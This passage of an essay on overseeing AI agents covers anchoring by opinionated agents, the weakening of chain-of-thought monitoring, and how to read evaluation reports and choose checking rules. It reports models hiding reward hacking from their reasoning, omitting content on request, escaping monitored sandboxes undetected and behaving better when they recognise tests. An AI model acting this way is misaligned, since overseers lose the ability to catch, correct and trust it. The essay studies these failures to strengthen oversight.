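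The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, though with 50 people there could still have been a real effect of moderate size. The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices, because what an analyst measures, and on which farms, helps determine whether the program looks worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

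On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no view beforehand. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. KIberblick compares this to anchoring (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), in which the first number or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later judgments towards it.

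The analysts said little about this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately and may not have been hiding anything, since people who are asked for reasons naturally give them without saying who suggested them. People can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which listing prices swayed experienced real estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the professionals largely denied it.

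This agent was instructed to take sides, so a real one might be less influential. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the data were synthetic. The trial compared agents that favoured opposite options, so it can't show whether an opinionated human colleague would have swayed people as much. But agents can favour particular options without being told to. In a separate test, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same model, their studies may agree because the model tends to make the same choices, and a second analyst who uses that model to check the first one's work adds less independent judgment than the organisation thinks.

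### What a check can and can't settle

A verification-first norm gives the analyst little help with these choices. The analyst can confirm that the agent measured yield per hectare correctly, but checking can't show that choosing that measure was an error. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that over-reliance and under-reliance are meaningful only when a decision has a right answer. The same is true of catch rates and wrongful rejection rates. As KIberblick observes, a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't notice the agent's influence, since the decision contains no mistake.

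Default distrust doesn't solve the problem either. If an analyst always rejected the option the agent favoured, the choice would still depend on the coin. Following the agent on any one of these choices may be reasonable, as it would be with a colleague, but several such choices can determine the result while everyone believes the analyst made them.

An analyst can check how much the choices matter. Four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations, and an agent can run all 16 quickly. If the program looks worthwhile in 15 of them, the analyst can stop worrying about the agent's preferences, but if it looks worthwhile in only eight, the recommendation depends on choices that the analyst has to defend. Turner likewise wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why the choices fit the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusions. Running every combination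 works well for calculations. For a memo that recommends one supplier over another, the closest equivalent is to ask the agent for the best case for the other supplier.

### What written reasoning can leave out

An agent's reasoning could show an overseer why it favoured an option. It might also reveal an intention to misbehave, which is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls reading it a new opportunity for AI safety. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies develop models could weaken it.

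The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that an agent's monitor is typically another AI model, which reviews the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. A person comes in later, to read a passage the monitor flagged or to work out what happened after an incident. Both tasks are harder if the reasoning omits what mattered.

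An AI's explanation may omit some of its reasoning because the model didn't need to write it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AISI's findings, describes how the institute measured this ability with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models tested before it. Mathematics is a different skill from planning to deceive a reviewer, but skipping a test and reporting that it passed would presumably take much less thought than a 40-minute problem.

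Models can also leave something out on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, though they still had difficulty doing this throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to omit the content, and has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

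Training can produce the same result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

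Anyone judging this model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 the model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, including 46 it didn't mention. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The original run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

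These problems will probably get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

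### What written reasoning still reveals

Despite all this, written reasoning is still worth reading, at least for now. Even at the end of Google's faulty training run, 63.6% of the model's shortcuts were mentioned in its reasoning. A monitor that ignored the reasoning would have had to find all the shortcuts from the solutions alone.

Monitoring an agent's actions also has weaknesses. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name.

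The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Still, the trend suggests that an organisation can't safely rely on the record of actions without the reasoning. The test doesn't show how many more escapes a monitor with access to the reasoning would have caught.

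AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, even though it is becoming less reliable. An organisation should therefore check actions and results as well as the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

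Suppose the billing agent takes a shortcut in 2% of its tasks and mentions 63.6% of these shortcuts in its reasoning, the same rate as Google's model. Suppose also that its reasoning contains an equally suspicious passage in 1% of the tasks where it takes no shortcut. When the monitor finds such a passage, the chance that the agent took a shortcut rises from 2% to about 56%, which easily justifies a close look. When it finds none, the chance falls to 0.7%.

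The second figure is much less trustworthy than the first because it depends on how often the agent takes shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning, which the billing company has no good way of knowing. If the agent never mentioned its shortcuts, the chance would still be 2% after a clean record. A suspicious passage would be worth investigating in any case. But clean reasoning does not prove that the work is safe, and the less an organisation knows about the model, the less clean reasoning should reassure it.

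### Using each kind of explanation

The billing team should therefore check the actual change when the agent's reasoning contains an alarming remark, but shouldn't skip a check it would otherwise make just because there is no such remark. The team should also avoid teaching the agent to hide these remarks. Recent models can omit content on request, so an instruction to keep its notes "professional" or free of doubts might remove the passages that a monitor needs. If the reasoning reveals a bad habit, the team should correct the behaviour and leave the reasoning alone.

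When the agent cites evidence, the reviewer should open the source. An organisation can make this easier by requiring a link to the exact line or page, and can log how often reviewers open the links. Blanchard and colleagues recommend records of behaviour like these because people's reported confidence and satisfaction are weak evidence of whether they checked. The reviewer still needs to look for evidence the agent didn't cite, at least when a missing case or log entry could change the decision.

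A justification is most useful as a list of claims to test. If the agent writes that two processes collided, the reviewer can look for the collision in the log. A justification with no testable claims should count for very little, however well written it is.

On judgment calls, people can record their own view before they read the agent's. A manager choosing between suppliers might write down that reliable delivery matters more than price and that the current supplier looks better, and then open the agent's memo. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could also ask for the user's assessment first or give the best argument for each option. KIberblick adds that a team's decision records should list the alternatives the agent proposed and those that people examined themselves.

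The trial didn't test any of these remedies, and its results give some reason to doubt them. Analysts who had already taken a side still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Someone new to a subject may have no view worth recording. The practice also takes time, so teams need to decide which choices require a person's independent judgment and set aside time for those.

A manager's written first view is useful even if the manager later abandons it, because the organisation can count how often managers change their minds and in which direction. Some changes will be improvements, since the agent may know something the manager didn't. But if managers nearly always end up agreeing with the agent and can't name a fact that changed their minds, their signatures are weak evidence that anyone besides the agent has judged the question.

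## Reading evaluation reports on AI models

Unlike an agent's explanation of one piece of work, an evaluation report covers the model itself. The billing company could not repeat the tests in the report it read, so under a strict verification-first norm it could not have relied on the report at all. But a careful reader can check parts of a report without access to the model, and can often tell how much of the rest must be taken on trust.

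### From a test result to a claim about risk

Suppose a developer reports that its model deleted no data without permission in 300 test tasks, and concludes that the model is safe to use on live databases. That conclusion holds only if the testers used the version that customers get, chose tasks that resembled real work, tried hard enough to provoke such deletions, and scored the results correctly. The results must also support a claim about live databases.

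The version tested matters because developers may keep changing a model and its safeguards until release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so readers had to rely solely on OpenAI's assurance that it was safe to release.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A report that a model can't do something therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. Their effort matters much less to a report that the model can do something, since one genuine success is enough to show it.

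A test also becomes less useful once a model solves nearly every task, because it can no longer show how much better the next model is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's post about Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that the company's best tests of automated research had reached this point. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but less confidently than before.

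The last step, from results to risk, is often the easiest to check, because anyone can do the arithmetic from the report. By the rule used earlier, 300 tasks without a deletion give 95% confidence that the deletion rate is below about 1%. A company whose agents handle 10,000 similar tasks a month could still lose data about 100 times a month.

| Step | What the text can show | What takes access | What takes a rerun |
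|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the name and date match the product | Whether the developer changed it after testing | Whether the released version gets the same results |
| Tests | How many tasks there were, and of what kind | Which tests the developer left out | Whether new tasks give similar results |
| Elicitation | Which tools and how many attempts the model had | Why it failed when it did | Whether more effort raises the score |
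| Scoring | Whether the totals add up | How the graders marked each answer | Whether other graders agree |
| Inference to risk | Whether the conclusion follows from the results | Whether unpublished evidence contradicts it | Usually nothing more |

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much can remain impossible to check even after an outside evaluator has looked closely. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If models help build their successors, outsiders may have less time to assess each one before the next arrives.

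According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the estimate and held about fifteen interviews. METR saw training metrics, computing use, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. For those models, METR had to work from scores that Anthropic supplied.

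Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

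METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

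### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had significantly accelerated its research, but put the speed-up below a factor of two. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

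The two organisations had nearly the same number, so a rerun would not have settled their disagreement over how to describe a figure so close to a round number and what followed from it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

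METR's review of the previous risk report, from February, separates a claim from the evidence for it even more clearly. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

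In that case, a reader who trusted Anthropic would have accepted poor evidence, and one who distrusted it would have rejected a conclusion that METR thought was right. METR's check also had limits. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

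### What a reader without access can conclude

Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above the old rate. But a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

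The figure of "about twice" is more a matter of judgment, because METR's public analyses vary so widely around it. METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up is weaker still, since METR calls it substantially uncertain and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. Readers have the least evidence about what might slow progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks for the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

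The reader has to decide how far to trust METR on those last claims. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies meter AI use). One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway and contradicted Anthropic on the threshold, which is decent evidence that these pressures did not control its conclusions, but weaker evidence about pressures the evaluators might not notice in themselves.

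Some errors arise after the evaluators have finished. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. The article omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks and gives the comparison period as one year instead of 19 months. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Readers could easily confuse that figure with METR's, but it measures something else, and a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run. A reader can catch both mistakes by comparing the wording with METR's summary.

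### Deciding which reports deserve an audit

Two ideas from economics help to explain when a report is worth checking and how distrust affects the people who write it. The first comes from lending. A lender can't see how a borrower's business did without paying for an audit, and auditing everyone would waste money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) showed that if the lender can't audit at random, the best contract sets a fixed repayment and calls for an audit only when the borrower reports being unable to pay it. A borrower who pays in full owes the same amount however well the business did, so only one who claims to be unable to pay might gain by lying.

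The same reasoning suggests auditing claims that benefit whoever makes them. A developer that announces its model has crossed a danger threshold may have to pay for new safeguards, so readers have less reason to doubt the announcement. An audit is more useful when a developer announces that its model is just below the threshold, as Anthropic did in August.

This works only if the lender can insist on an audit, the audit reveals the truth, and the borrower loses something by lying. Huang and colleagues note that an institution controls verification in such models, but readers of AI reports usually have no control over it. Anthropic chose its evaluator and could refuse requests, and eleven weeks of work still left a range from 1.3 to 3. It is also hard to tell which claims benefit a developer, since claims of rapid progress may please investors but alarm regulators. If nearly every risk report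 concludes that risk is low, a rule to audit reassuring claims would select nearly every report, so universal audits may be right after all for the most capable models.

### How distrust affects what companies publish

The second idea is about why anyone voluntarily publishes unflattering evidence. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers who can prove their quality may end up revealing it even when no law requires them to.

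In a simple example, many developers have models with safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer can prove its score or stay silent. If all stay silent, readers assume each model scores 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Readers then know that the silent ones average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish as well. This continues until all but the lowest scorers have published.

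Now let publishing cost a developer c, measured in the same points, and let readers be distrustful. They move only a fraction w of the way from what they assume about a silent developer to the published score. If every developer above some cut-off t publishes, the silent ones average t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains as much as it pays, so

w·(t − t/2) = c, which gives t = 2c/w

If the cost is 10 points and readers fully believe proven scores, every developer scoring above 20 publishes. If readers give the evidence half the weight it deserves, only those scoring above 40 do. At a fifth of the weight, the cut-off reaches 100 and nobody publishes. Distrusting every report by default can therefore remove evidence that a more selective reader would have used.

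The argument still depends on suspicion, because developers publish only if readers think badly of those that don't. Under the theory, readers should believe what a company has proved and assume the worst about what it could have shown but didn't. A norm of distrusting evidence as much as silence is therefore mistaken.

AI developers only partly fit the theory. It requires readers to know that the evidence exists, but a company that never mentions a test may not have run it. It also requires evidence that can be proved, and much of what Anthropic showed METR can't be proved to anyone else. A company may also have an acceptable reason for silence, such as the one Anthropic gave for its redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also defended the redactions on commercial grounds, while conceding that they hindered outside checks of METR's findings. Since such reasons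 are plausible, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic hid bad news. Where the law requires publication, the incentive matters less, though a company would still decide how much detail to give beyond the minimum.

Some readers reward openness. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first skeptical of such reports, but came away with a moderately better opinion of the company because it had revealed alarming things it did not have to. His opinion depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". If every reader had treated the disclosure only as further proof that Anthropic was unreliable, the company would have had less reason to disclose the next problem.

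### Reasons to distrust a report anyway

Selective reporting can make true results misleading. Suppose a test gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If a developer ran one such test and would have published the result either way, a reassuring result triples the odds that the model is safe. If the developer ran five independent tests and published only the best result, almost all safe models and 83% of dangerous ones would have a reassuring result, so publishing one raises the odds by only about a fifth. The reader sees the same text in both cases, so it matters whether the developer announced its tests in advance.

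Developers usually have a stake in the outcome too, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts. Outside evaluators are more independent but still depend on the companies for access. According to its website, METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Evaluators can't do this kind of work without access, so the fear of losing it could discourage harsh conclusions even if nobody asks for gentler ones.

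A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. If the model in the earlier example recognised 80% of its 300 tasks as tests and took care only in those, only the other 60 would show how it normally behaves. The 95% limit on its deletion rate would then rise from 1% to 5%, or from 100 deletions a month to 500. A developer's reputation for honesty doesn't remove this doubt, because the clean result would mislead an honest developer too.

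### What audits and standards would let readers stop checking

The word "independent" covers very different arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of another part of the August report, drew only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers could not have found anything that the report left out. Much of the evidence in the November assessment was redacted, but the people who wrote it had seen far more than these reviewers had.

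In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises deeper access in future. It describes giving a METR team access like an employee's and sets a standard of independence that includes not holding shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace. Evaluators who can investigate for themselves depend less on what the company decides to show them, so readers could worry less that the evidence was selected to flatter the company. Readers would still have to ask about redactions, which Anthropic can require for some sensitive findings.

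Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Readers need more than this pledge before they can stop checking anything. They need the published audits and the terms under which the auditors worked.

METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions is more immediately useful. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can stop wondering about most of the missing material. In November, readers learned from the same practice that the missing material mattered a great deal.

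When a company reports on a fixed schedule, readers can tell when a report is missing and don't have to guess whether the company had anything to report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months and commits the company to "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders. Readers still have to check what each report omits.

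More access alone does not make results reproducible. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, argues Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes. When a second team can run the same test, readers don't have to trust the first team's scoring. But the problem with GPT-5.5 remains unless the second team tests the released version.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report so that legislators can check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. The public would rely on what legislators chose to say about it, but would at least have a second account from people who don't need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

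### An order for reading a report

A reader who starts by asking whether a company is trustworthy may never get to the evidence. In the following order, the reader judges the author's trustworthiness only after identifying which claims depend on the author's word.

1. **Write the claim down in full.** Include the model, the kind of task and the comparison. "Twice as fast" becomes "about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025". If neither a yes nor a no would change your decision, stop here.

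2. **Match it to your own case.** Check that the version is the one you will use and that the tests resemble your work. A report on an earlier version may be accurate and still tell you little.

3. **Assume the author is honest and competent.** Would the evidence then establish the claim? Redo the simple arithmetic, and look for worn-out tests and low scores with no account of elicitation. Anthropic's February survey would have failed at this step, whatever the reader thought of Anthropic.

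4. **List what you have to take on trust, and only now consider the author.** Ask what the author would gain from an error in this direction, whether they chose the tests before seeing the results, and who could contradict them. Let the answers lower your confidence in the items on the list but not in the parts you have checked.

5. **Find out what an outside reviewer saw.** Read the terms of access and redaction before the findings. Someone who read only the report can vouch for its reasoning, while someone who saw the internal data can also vouch for some of the facts.

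6. **Treat an unsupported claim as unknown, not as false.** If the report doesn't establish that a model is safe on live databases, that is no evidence that it is dangerous. The billing company could run the agent on a copy of its database for a week and count the deletions. This would test the version it has, on the work it needs done, without depending on anyone's opinion of the developer.

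## Choosing a checking rule and testing whether it works

A week's trial on a copy of its database would show the billing company roughly how often the agent deletes data. The company would then need to decide what people should check once the agent works on the live system. Under a strict verification-first norm, people check every output. The alternative is selective checking, in which people closely check some outputs, chosen by risk or at random, and let the rest through.

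### The rules an organisation can adopt

| Rule | Where it suits | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Few outputs, cheap and decisive checks, irreversible harm, or a new system | Grows with every output | People skim |
| Check by risk | Somebody can tell in advance which outputs could do the most damage | Close checks of the risky group, and upkeep of the risk score | Errors in the group that counts as safe |
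| Check a random sample | Many similar outputs whose errors the company can repair | Whatever the company decides to spend | Most errors go through |
| Approve plans instead of steps | Long tasks where the main danger is a misunderstanding | A few minutes per task | A sensible plan followed by a faulty command |
| Require a second independent check | A few grave decisions | About twice the checking time | The second person repeats the first one's answer |
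| Let software decide routine cases | Frequent actions with clear criteria and a measured error rate | Building and testing the software | Nobody sees what it misses |

Checking everything makes sense when there isn't much to check. A lawyer who files three briefs a month can open every case that an AI tool cites. It also makes sense when a check takes little effort and settles whether the output is right. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose dividing accounting work along these lines. Anyone can compare a loan balance with the loan contract, so a firm may as well check every balance, but no quick check will settle whether a client's plan to refinance its debts is credible. They warn that mandatory verification can "become ceremonial". They haven't yet tested their scheme on working accountants.

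The other two good reasons to check everything are that a mistake could cause irreversible harm and that the system is new and has no track record. The second reason applies only until the team has recorded a few hundred results.

These conditions can conflict. If an agent permanently deletes thousands of files a day, every deletion is worth checking, but nobody has time to check them all. The company should then change the agent's setup instead of the checking rule, for example by keeping backups for a month so it can reverse deletions, or by limiting which folders the agent can access.

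Checking by risk saves the most time, but the low-risk group can still contain most of the errors if it is large enough. Suppose the billing agent makes 10,000 changes and a risk score marks 1,000 of them as risky. If 3% of the risky changes and 0.5% of the rest are wrong, the risky group contains 30 errors and the low-risk group contains 45. The rule is still sensible if the errors in the risky group are the expensive ones.

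The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that it is a mistake to assume an AI will flag the cases it can't handle. Automated systems often can't recognise the limits of their own abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case over. Routing cases by the AI's confidence has the same weakness, although it worked for fact-checking at Google DeepMind.

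Checking a random sample stops few errors by itself. A team that checks a random 5% of changes and catches 70% of the errors in them will stop 3.5% of all errors. But the sample also lets the team estimate how many errors get past the other rules, so I would add random sampling to any of them.

Approving a plan works only if the agent must then follow it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, where the agent can still proceed after a person records a rejection, from an effective gate, where the rejection blocks the next step. A company can test which one it has by rejecting a harmless request and seeing whether the agent carries it out anyway.

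The same work recommends handing decisions to software one class of action at a time. A good record on running tests is no evidence that the software will install packages safely, so each class needs its own good record before the software can act without approval. Some actions should always need a person's approval. Anthropic's classifier had trouble judging what the user had agreed to, so a company should start with actions where the user's consent is rarely in question.

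### Breast screening: fewer second readings

The best test of a risk-based rule comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

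Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These are the closest equivalent in screening to errors that a check failed to catch, although some of the tumours probably grew after the scan.

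The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 with standard reading. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and wrongly recalled 1.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Because the false alarm rate was no higher with the AI, the higher catch rate can't have come from a greater readiness to recall women alone.

It also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, 100 scans needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so roughly one scan in eight still had two readers.

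The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new arrangement if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than the old one. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the arrangement passed narrowly. The trial found only 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women. A company that wants to measure rare failures by waiting for them will need either a huge number of cases or a long time.

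The trial also reduced second readings and gave radiologists the AI's marks at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the marks. Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second check on low-risk items, but it provides little evidence about dropping the only check.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers checked the new rule's safety partway through by analysing the first 80,033 women. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 5.1 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was reasonable evidence that detection had not got worse. An organisation that moves from checking everything to checking by risk can plan a similar early analysis and go back to the old rule if the results are bad.

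A risk score also depends on the software version that produces it. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of one AI model. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, an update like this would reduce the share of those cancers that only one radiologist read from 12.9% to 6.5%. Another update could increase that share, even if the rule stayed the same.

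The score was much better at picking out cancers that radiologists had found at screening than interval cancers, which screening had missed. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half would have had a single reader.

Some hospitals have tried using the AI as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a conference for discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The trial found this better than conventional reading. This method does not reduce the number of readings, but it keeps the radiologists' judgments independent of the AI's. The hospital records on medicines suggest that this independence is worth protecting.

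### Medicines: when the second check isn't independent

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did 93.5% of these checks.

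Only 36 of the nurses' double-checks were independent, covering 1% of the doses that required one. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by giving the answer and asking for confirmation. Errors were not significantly less likely in doses that received the mandated double-check than in doses where nurses skipped it or left it incomplete. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, so the mandated checks took about 355 hours in total.

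The study included too few independent double-checks to judge whether they work. The comparison was also imprecise because nurses rarely broke the rule. The odds of an error with the check could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher.

Results were better for voluntary checks. Where the hospital let nurses decide, they double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps nurses paid more attention to checks they had chosen to make, or recognised the doses where a second look would help. More careful nurses may also have made more voluntary checks, in which case the checks themselves explain less of the difference.

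The wider evidence that double-checking works is thin. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found only one high-quality study in which it reduced errors, and none in which it reduced harm to patients, according to PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking. At 6.4 minutes a check, that difference would mean about 124 hours of checking to prevent one error. Spending that long is clearly worthwhile to prevent a fatal dose of an opioid, but not to prevent a vitamin from being given an hour late.

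In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agrees that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks judiciously. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies. They want hospitals to define an independent check, require it in higher-risk situations and provide enough staff to do it. Nurses already make this choice informally, skipping the check when the risk seems low or when they feel sure of a colleague. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse's work, and more staff wouldn't fix that.

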